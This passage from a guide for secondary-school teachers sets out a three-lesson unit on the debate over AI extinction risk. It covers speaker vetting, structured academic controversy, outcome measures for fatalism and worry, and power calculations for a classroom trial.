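| Does it treat disputed claims as facts, in either direction? | You can correct or label them before students see them. |
| When did someone last check the facts? | The material has a date, and you have rechecked its claims about what AI can do. |
| How frightening are the images, stories and title? | They help to explain an argument, and you have seen them in advance. |
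| What will the speaker say if a student asks whether there is any hope? | The answer neither promises safety nor treats disaster as certain. |
| Will anyone collect names, email addresses, signatures or applications? | Nobody will do so in the lesson. Families can look at optional programmes later. |
| Does a programme put students in touch with adults or an online community? | You know who supervises the contact and how students can report a problem. |
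| What is the evidence that it works? | The provider doesn't present satisfaction ratings or changed opinions as proof of understanding. |
| Who will answer students' questions next week? | A teacher will stay in the room and has time for a follow-up lesson. |

Soares could pass if students had already studied the sceptics' reasons, knew that he campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, and spent the next lesson looking for the weakest step in his argument. A company engineer who came to explain how language models work could pass on similar terms. If either insisted on speaking at an assembly with no time for questions, the school should say no.

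## A worked lesson sequence and a test of whether it succeeded

The class's own teacher has to teach most of the unit, even if visitors come in. Three 50-minute lessons are enough to cover what people know about advanced AI risk, why experts disagree and who can do what about it with students aged 15 to 16. No school has tried the sequence below, so it includes a test of whether students understood the dispute and whether the lessons left any of them hopeless, scornful or too worried to sleep.

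### Lesson plans that already exist

*Lesson Plan* (Michaelsen, 2024) builds a class around a PBS video in which Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that unchecked AI will doom humanity, while the investor Reid Hoffman sees AI as a tool that people can manage. Students take notes on threats and benefits, split into groups that study one or the other, and write an essay on whether AI is more of a threat or a benefit. But the experts don't dispute that AI has benefits. Someone can expect AI to cure cancer and also fear that it will kill everyone, so the benefits group never has to answer the worried researchers' argument.

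Michaelsen's later *Lesson Plan* gets closer to the real dispute. It starts from a Guardian article in which experts urge AI companies to calculate the odds of losing control, as scientists calculated the odds that the first nuclear test would set fire to the atmosphere. Students discuss whether anyone can put a meaningful number on such a risk, and compare how different news sources describe it. These are good exercises, but the main readings cover the warning and its supporters, and none presents a sceptic's own argument. The plan also has no timings and no advice on what to do if a student gets upset.

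DebateUS's *Teaching AI*, a high-school curriculum updated in August 2026, has thirteen modules, more than most schools have time for. It leaves superintelligence until the last, after students have learned how developers train models and how agents go wrong. The twelfth module gives students four competing definitions of artificial general intelligence and five questions to ask about any prediction, which should stay useful for longer than a list of dates. It deliberately contains no specific forecasts. The last module includes a note on student anxiety. DebateUS goes too far in suggesting that almost every disagreement about these systems is about terms, since Evan Hubinger and Gary Marcus could agree on every definition and still disagree about the danger.

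### Features of climate lessons that worked

*Identifying effective climate change education strategies* (Monroe, Plate and colleagues, 2017) is the best source of evidence on what to put in the lessons. It screened 959 publications on climate education and found only 49 that had evaluated a lesson or programme, 28 of them in primary or secondary schools. Two recurring features, material that mattered to students' own lives and active work with that material, are common to most good teaching. Four others seemed particularly useful for a controversial subject: students discussed differing views, met scientists or worked with real data, confronted their own misconceptions, and carried out projects in their school or community.

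Students seem to learn more from discussing the work than from listening quietly. In one of the studies, on-task discussion was linked to more learning, but quiet attention was not. However, when Swedish researchers watched 16- and 17-year-olds discuss climate change over a ten-week project, the students drifted towards consensus and rarely offered counter-arguments, which is a good reason to assign sides in a lesson about a dispute.

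Monroe and colleagues relied on each study's own explanation of why its programme had worked, and some of those explanations came from people who had designed the programme. Most of the programmes also taught settled science, so they could count greater concern among students as a success. A one-hour school assembly with music and graphics raised concern, for example, and had the most effect on students who had been doubtful or dismissive. Someone teaching about AI risk can't use the same measure, because the aim is understanding rather than concern. The findings on discussion and misconceptions probably apply best to AI, and those on school projects apply least, because a class can do nothing about AI comparable to the energy projects that cut electricity use in some British schools by an average of 35%.

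### Lesson one: what is known

The lesson starts with what students have already heard. A three-week American chemistry unit in the review began similarly. Before any laboratory work, students discussed their reactions to news about global warming, then studied the positions of five invented organisations.

Each group of four needs about ten statement cards. The teacher needs blank slips, an envelope and a line on the board marked from 0% to 100%.

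| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | On a folded slip with their initials outside, students write what they have heard AI might do to humanity and where they heard it. The teacher seals the slips in the envelope until lesson three. |
| 6–14 | The teacher explains misuse and loss of control, and the difference between present AI and the systems that worry researchers. |
| 14–29 | Groups sort the cards into established facts, claims on which experts disagree and questions of value. |
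| 29–39 | The teacher puts ten invented estimates on the line as dots, and students work out the median and the mean. |
| 39–44 | The class corrects two common mistakes about what each camp believes. |
| 44–50 | Students fill in the exit slip, which has a box to tick if they'd like to talk to someone, then copy down ordinary homework. |

The teacher could open like this:

> "You've probably heard that AI might kill everyone, and also that this is rubbish. People who know a lot about AI have said both. Today we're only sorting out what anybody actually knows. You don't have to decide who's right or tell us how you feel."

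The teacher needs to correct two misconceptions about the debate: that worried researchers think AI would have to become conscious or start hating people to be dangerous, and that sceptics think AI is harmless. Students who believe either one in lesson two will spend their time attacking a view that nobody on the other side holds.

### Lesson two: why experts disagree

The second lesson uses structured academic controversy, which David and Roger Johnson developed at the University of Minnesota in the 1970s and also call constructive controversy. In a debate, one side tries to beat the other. Here, two pairs argue opposite sides but have to finish a joint task. Johnson, Johnson and Smith (2000), in *Constructive Controversy*, divide the method into five steps:

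1. Each pair prepares the best case for the side the teacher has assigned.
2. Each pair presents its case while the other listens and takes notes.
3. The pairs argue freely, testing each other's evidence and defending their own.
4. They swap, and each pair makes the best case for the side it has just attacked.
5. Everyone drops their side, and the four students write a joint statement.

The teacher writes the motion on the board: "There is a serious chance that AI will cause human extinction this century." Below it, the teacher defines "serious" as at least one in a hundred. Without this definition, two pairs could agree about the danger and argue only about what "serious" means. "AI will cause human extinction" would be a worse motion, because even a worried researcher like Hubinger might have to argue against it.

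Each pair gets one page of about 300 words, without pictures. For the case for worry, the teacher could quote from Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026). The essay says extinction could be "more likely than not" but is "not guaranteed", and a student arguing this side should include both points. The teacher should leave out the essay's call for an international ban on more powerful AI, because the motion is only about the danger. The sceptics' page should be just as well written and could cover AI's lack of motives, the practical difficulty of killing everyone and the likelihood of early warnings.

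| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Students answer the motion privately, then the teacher explains the steps. |
| 4–13 | Pairs read their page and choose their three best reasons. |
| 13–19 | Each pair presents for three minutes. |
| 19–26 | The pairs question each other. |
| 26–32 | The pairs swap sides, take two minutes to prepare and present for two minutes each. |
| 32–42 | Each group writes its joint statement. |
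| 42–45 | Two groups read theirs aloud. |
| 45–50 | Students answer the motion privately again and fill in the exit slip. |

The timing is tight. *Constructive Controversy in Engineering Undergraduate, Masters, Doctorate, and Professional Settings* (Smith, Matusovich and Zou, 2017) allows adult students about 45 minutes for the discussion after they have done the reading. A teacher with a double period should use it. In a class of 25, one pair will have a third member.

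The swap is the most valuable step and the one students are most likely to treat as a joke, so it helps to set a standard:

> "Now change sides. Argue for the position you've just been attacking, well enough that the other pair says, 'Yes, that's what we meant.' We want to see that you understood it, whether or not you believe it."

The last step needs changing for this subject. Johnson and colleagues want the four students to find a position they can all accept, but four teenagers can't settle in ten minutes what researchers haven't settled in years. A group that had to agree would probably split the difference or give in to its most confident member. The statement should instead have three parts: what the group agrees on, where its members still disagree and why, and what evidence would change somebody's mind. A good one might read:

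> "We agree that today's AI can't wipe out humanity and that nobody has proved they could control AI much cleverer than us. We disagree about whether it would have aims of its own. Amir and Jess would worry less if researchers could read what a model was planning. Tom and Priya would worry more if an AI in normal use hid things from the people running it."

As an example of an expert who changed his mind, the teacher can use a January 2026 news story included in CUNY's *Module 3*, a set of teaching resources. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted superintelligence by 2027 but moved his forecast to the early 2030s. The teacher should check whether he has changed it again.

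### The evidence for structured academic controversy

Johnson and colleagues pooled experiments on the method and found that students who used it scored higher on achievement and decision-making than students who debated (by 0.40 standard deviations), sought quick agreement (0.68) or worked alone (0.87). The most relevant outcome for this lesson is perspective-taking, the ability to see an issue as someone else does. On that outcome, students who used the method outscored those who sought quick agreement by 0.91 standard deviations across nine comparisons, but outscored those who debated by only 0.22 across two comparisons.

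These are large effects for education, but there is reason for caution. The Johnsons invented the method and ran much of the research. The results also vary. Effects in the 39 studies in their later meta-analysis, *Energizing Learning* (2009), ranged from 0.20 to 2.18. In *Can conflict be constructive?* (1981), sixth graders who used the method learned more and understood both perspectives more accurately. But Smith, Johnson and Johnson found in *Effects of controversy on learning in cooperative groups* that 36 engineering students did about as well on tests whether their groups argued or sought agreement.

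Tenenbaum, Winstone and colleagues (2020), in *How Effective Is Peer Interaction in Facilitating Learning?*, pooled 71 studies of 7,103 people aged 4 to 18 and found that working with peers improved learning, with an average effect size of 0.40. Peer work helped more when adults told the children to reach a consensus, which is an argument against loosening the Johnsons' last step. However, consensus makes most sense when there is a right answer to find. A joint statement that records disagreements still lets the group agree on what those disagreements are.

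*Secondary Students and the Deliberation of Public Issues* (Avery, Levy and Simmons, 2014) is the study closest to an ordinary secondary classroom. Teachers attended three workshops and then led their classes through three controversies over six months, on issues such as assisted suicide and compulsory voting. Other teachers at the same schools taught as usual. Afterwards, the researchers asked students for reasons for and against school uniforms, a topic none of the classes had studied. Students from the deliberation classes gave more reasons for the side they rejected than the other students did. Encouragingly, this suggests they had learned a habit and not just facts about voting. But the researchers asked about uniforms only at the end, so the deliberation classes may have been better at this from the start.

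Opinions in the deliberation classes also moved closer together, with their variance falling from 4.04 to 2.29, while variance in the comparison classes rose slightly. When at least 60% of a class agreed, girls and students who didn't speak English at home were the most likely to move towards the majority. The researchers couldn't explain this with a questionnaire about avoiding conflict, and they couldn't tell whether arguments or social pressure had changed students' minds. Some convergence may be healthy on assisted suicide, but it would be odd for a class to converge on extinction by AI when the experts haven't, so students answer the motion privately before and after the lesson.

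A class that mostly leans one way may also move further in that direction, which *Effects of controversial contexts on opinion changes through discussion* describes as group polarisation. Exposure to opposing views tends to reduce this effect, so the swap should help.

Some groups will go through the steps without really arguing. Smith and colleagues describe eight student teams at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that used the method on engineering problems. Some teams combined their ideas politely, some let one side force its solution on the other, and some confronted their differences before looking for a synthesis. The teams that confronted their differences produced the best solutions. The polite teams got on well and felt they had learned the most about solving problems together, so a pleasant atmosphere is a poor guide to whether students have tested each other's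 reasons.

### Lesson three: who can do what

Model AI Assignments' *AI & Employment Lesson Plan* is a 60-minute high school lesson in which students study the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike and then draft AI policies as workers or decision-makers. Its designers think part of young people's anxiety comes from lessons that present AI as something that simply happens to society. The same approach suits advanced AI risk, provided nobody implies that a well-written policy would solve the control problem. Students will already know how to work in roles if they have done Day of AI's *AI Ethics Debate*, in which they argue about bias and privacy on behalf of companies, governments, educators and users.

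The materials are the envelope from lesson one and a set of four role cards: a research laboratory, a government, an AI company and a citizens' group. Each card lists two things its holder can do and one thing it can't. The government can pass a law, for example, but can't make other countries follow it.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | The teacher answers two or three questions from the exit slips. |
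| 5–14 | The class follows one safeguard against misuse, the screening of DNA orders, and looks for ways round it. The teacher explains why control of very capable AI is harder. |
| 14–29 | Each group takes a role and writes a proposal: what it would do, who would have to agree and how it might fail. |
| 29–38 | Groups swap proposals, write down the best objection and hand them back for one improvement. |
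| 38–46 | Students open their slips from lesson one and write underneath. |
| 46–50 | Students fill in the exit slip, then pack up. |

A proposal doesn't have to slow AI down. A company group may argue for releasing models sooner so that hospitals benefit, and a citizens' group may decide that deepfakes deserve more of its time than extinction. Oklahoma State University's *Are We Heading Towards a Future We Cannot Control?*, part of an open textbook, has students argue for or against regulating artificial general intelligence. That exercise is reasonable, but using it here would leave out researchers, companies and anybody who wants a different rule.

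For the closing activity, the teacher gives back the slips:

> "Read what you wrote in the first lesson. Underneath, write one thing you'd say differently now and one thing you still don't know. Some of you will be more worried than you were, and some less. I'm not marking that. Adults with a lot more power than you are responsible for how this goes, and you've just seen some of what they could try. Come and see me if you want to follow it up, but it's also fine if you'd rather not think about it for a while."

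The idea comes from *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (2026), which describes an AI ethics course that ended with high-school students revisiting their first definitions of responsible AI. Students can see for themselves whether their thinking has changed, and the teacher doesn't have to announce a conclusion.

### What to measure

Nearly 180 students took that course, and 97.8% completed it. But the course carried college credit, which gave students a reason to finish even if they didn't understand the material. Students can also be enthusiastic about a lesson without learning much from it. In *Translating an In-Class Deliberation Module to a Two-Year College Introductory Chemistry Course*, students rated a discussion 4.46 out of 5, and 21 of 24 felt more motivated to improve water quality afterward, but their average score on ten true-or-false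 questions about lead in water rose by less than 0.2 points.

The AI lessons need four outcomes. The items below are drafts, so a few students should first explain in their own words what each one means.

| Outcome | Sample items | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about each camp | "Give up to three reasons why some researchers think AI could cause human extinction. Now give up to three reasons why others doubt it." | One point for each separate reason that people in that camp would accept as theirs. Score the camps separately. |
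| Fatalism | "AI is going to cause human extinction." "Nothing people do now will change how AI turns out." | The student agrees with both. |
| Dismissal | "It isn't worth anyone's time to think about whether AI could cause extinction." "What is the best argument against your view, and why doesn't it convince you?" | The student agrees with the first and can't answer any real argument in the second. |
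| Worry that impairs daily life | "In the past two weeks, on how many days did worry make it hard to sleep? To do schoolwork? To enjoy time with friends?" "What were you worried about?" | Seven days or more on any of the three, with AI among the reasons. |

The accuracy item copies the school-uniform question. Avery and colleagues also asked students whether they knew a lot about each issue, and the answers hardly changed. They point out that students who learn how complicated an issue is may become less sure that they know much about it. Asking for reasons avoids this problem. Two people should mark the answers without knowing which class they came from or whether students wrote them before or after the lessons.

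The test measures fatalism and dismissal with two items each, to avoid counting pessimism alone as fatalism or considered scepticism as dismissal. The worry item doesn't mention AI until students do, which avoids attributing every bad night to the lessons, but it will miss a student who doesn't want to write the reason down.

Students answer a questionnaire about a week before lesson one, a few days after lesson three, and again three months later. A questionnaire on the final afternoon would mostly measure what students remembered from that afternoon. The first questionnaire should also ask students how good they think they are with AI, since Heilala and colleagues found that less confident students had more concerns about AI.

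Researchers need to match each student's three sets of answers, so the forms should carry code numbers instead of names. One member of the pastoral staff keeps the list of codes and reads the worry answers the same day. Students should know this before they start. They might answer more frankly if the forms were completely anonymous, but then nobody could help a student who wrote that they hadn't slept for a week.

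### Why the average misleads

Schools can't tell whether the lessons succeeded by asking students for their extinction estimates and checking whether the average changes. An invented class of 25 shows why. To keep the arithmetic simple, all students in the same row give the same estimate.

| | Before | After | Each student's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatalists | 6 | 3 | 70% |
| Dismissers | 9 | 5 | 0% |
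| Everyone else | 10 | 17 | 30% |
| Class mean | 28.8% | 28.8% | |

Before the lessons, the 25 students' estimates add up to 6 × 70 + 9 × 0 + 10 × 30 = 720, which gives a mean of 28.8%. Afterwards, they add up to 3 × 70 + 5 × 0 + 17 × 30 = 720, so the mean is the same. Three students have lowered their estimates by 40 points each and four have raised theirs by 30, so the changes cancel out. The median also stays at 30%. A school that looked only at the averages would conclude that the lessons had done nothing, though seven students have moved out of the two groups that most concerned the teacher.

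Comparing means could also fail to detect real harm. If the class had started with the "after" numbers and ended with the "before" ones, the mean would still be 28.8%, but the number of fatalists would have doubled during the lessons. There is also no correct average to aim for. The rise in the mean estimate at the Harvard event, for example, couldn't show whether the audience had understood the sceptics.

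Even the counts don't show how many students changed their views. The number of fatalists would fall from 6 to 3 if three students stopped being fatalists, but also if five did and two others became fatalists. The second case is more worrying, and teachers can detect it only by matching each student's answers from before and after the lessons.

One class also can't show that the lessons caused the change. If the lessons had no effect and the students who changed were equally likely to move toward or away from fatalism, all three would still move away from it one time in eight. Students who give extreme answers on a bad day also tend to give milder ones later, whatever they are taught.

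### How many classes a trial needs

A proper trial compares classes that have had the lessons with similar classes that haven't. Researchers should assign whole classes at random, because students in the same room talk to each other. The comparison classes can have the lessons after the three-month questionnaire. The comparison matters especially for AI because if another post like Jacob Coxon's resignation appeared halfway through, it would reach both groups, and researchers wouldn't attribute its effects to the lessons.

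The size of the trial depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose that is a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in accuracy scores, and that researchers want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the number of students in each group is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the power. Because the effect is squared, detecting one that is half as large would take four times as many students.

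This calculation treats every student as independent, which classmates aren't. They share a teacher, hear the same jokes and copy each other's opinions, so 25 answers from one class contain less information than 25 answers from 25 schools. The intraclass correlation measures this. A value of 0.05 means that 5% of the variation in answers lies between classes and the rest lies within them. The number of students then has to grow by a factor of

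1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2

That makes 175 × 2.2 = 385 students in each group. Dividing by 25 gives 15.4, so each group needs 16 classes, and the whole trial needs 32 classes and 800 students.

The 0.05 is an assumption, and the number of classes needed is sensitive to it. At 0.10, each group would need 24. Absence matters less, since 18 classes per group would be enough even if five students in every class missed the last questionnaire.

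Harm is harder to detect because it's rarer. Suppose impairing worry affected 4% of students in the comparison classes and the lessons doubled that to 8%. With the same assumptions, researchers would need about 49 classes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If a trial with 16 found "no significant increase in distress", that would be weak evidence that the lessons were safe. To detect harm this rare, researchers would have to ask the same questions in several trials and pool the results.

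A teacher with one class can't do any of this, but can still use the items to find out which students need help and what the class misunderstood. If ten teachers in different schools used the same wording and kept their results, they would have the beginnings of a study.

### Signs of failure and what to change

Most problems will show up in the exit slips or the joint statements well before the three-month questionnaire. The causes in the table are plausible guesses, and the best way to check them is to ask two or three students what happened.

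| Sign | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Students can give the reasons of only one camp. | One page was stronger, or the teacher's tone gave away a preference. | Rewrite the weaker page and ask a colleague with the opposite view to read both. |
| Accuracy improves but fatalism rises. | Students learned that the control problem is unsolved and little about what people are trying. | Protect the time for lesson three and mention one response in each earlier lesson. |
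| Dismissal doesn't change, and students keep joking about *Terminator*. | They picture today's chatbot, or they are hiding fear. | Show dated examples of what AI could do two years ago and now. Speak privately to the loudest joker. |
| Groups finish the joint statement in two minutes. | They are being polite. | Have each pair write down the other side's best argument before anyone starts the statement. |
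| One student dictates the statement. | The others have given in. | Give each student one part to write, and let anyone add a dissenting line. |
| Private answers bunch together after lesson two. | Students are following the majority. | Show the class the spread of its first answers, without names, before the discussion. |
| Several students name AI as the reason they can't sleep. | The lesson, the news or something at home has frightened them. | Follow the distress procedure and postpone the next lesson until staff know the cause. |
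| Students loved the lessons but can't explain either view. | The activities left too little time for the reasons. | Cut the number of cards and lengthen the reading. |
| The gains have gone after three months. | Nobody mentioned the subject again. | Spend 15 minutes on a new AI story a month later, using the same three-part statement. |
| The comparison classes changed just as much. | News coverage or the questionnaire itself changed students' answers. | Don't credit the lessons. Ask both groups what they have seen or heard since the start. |
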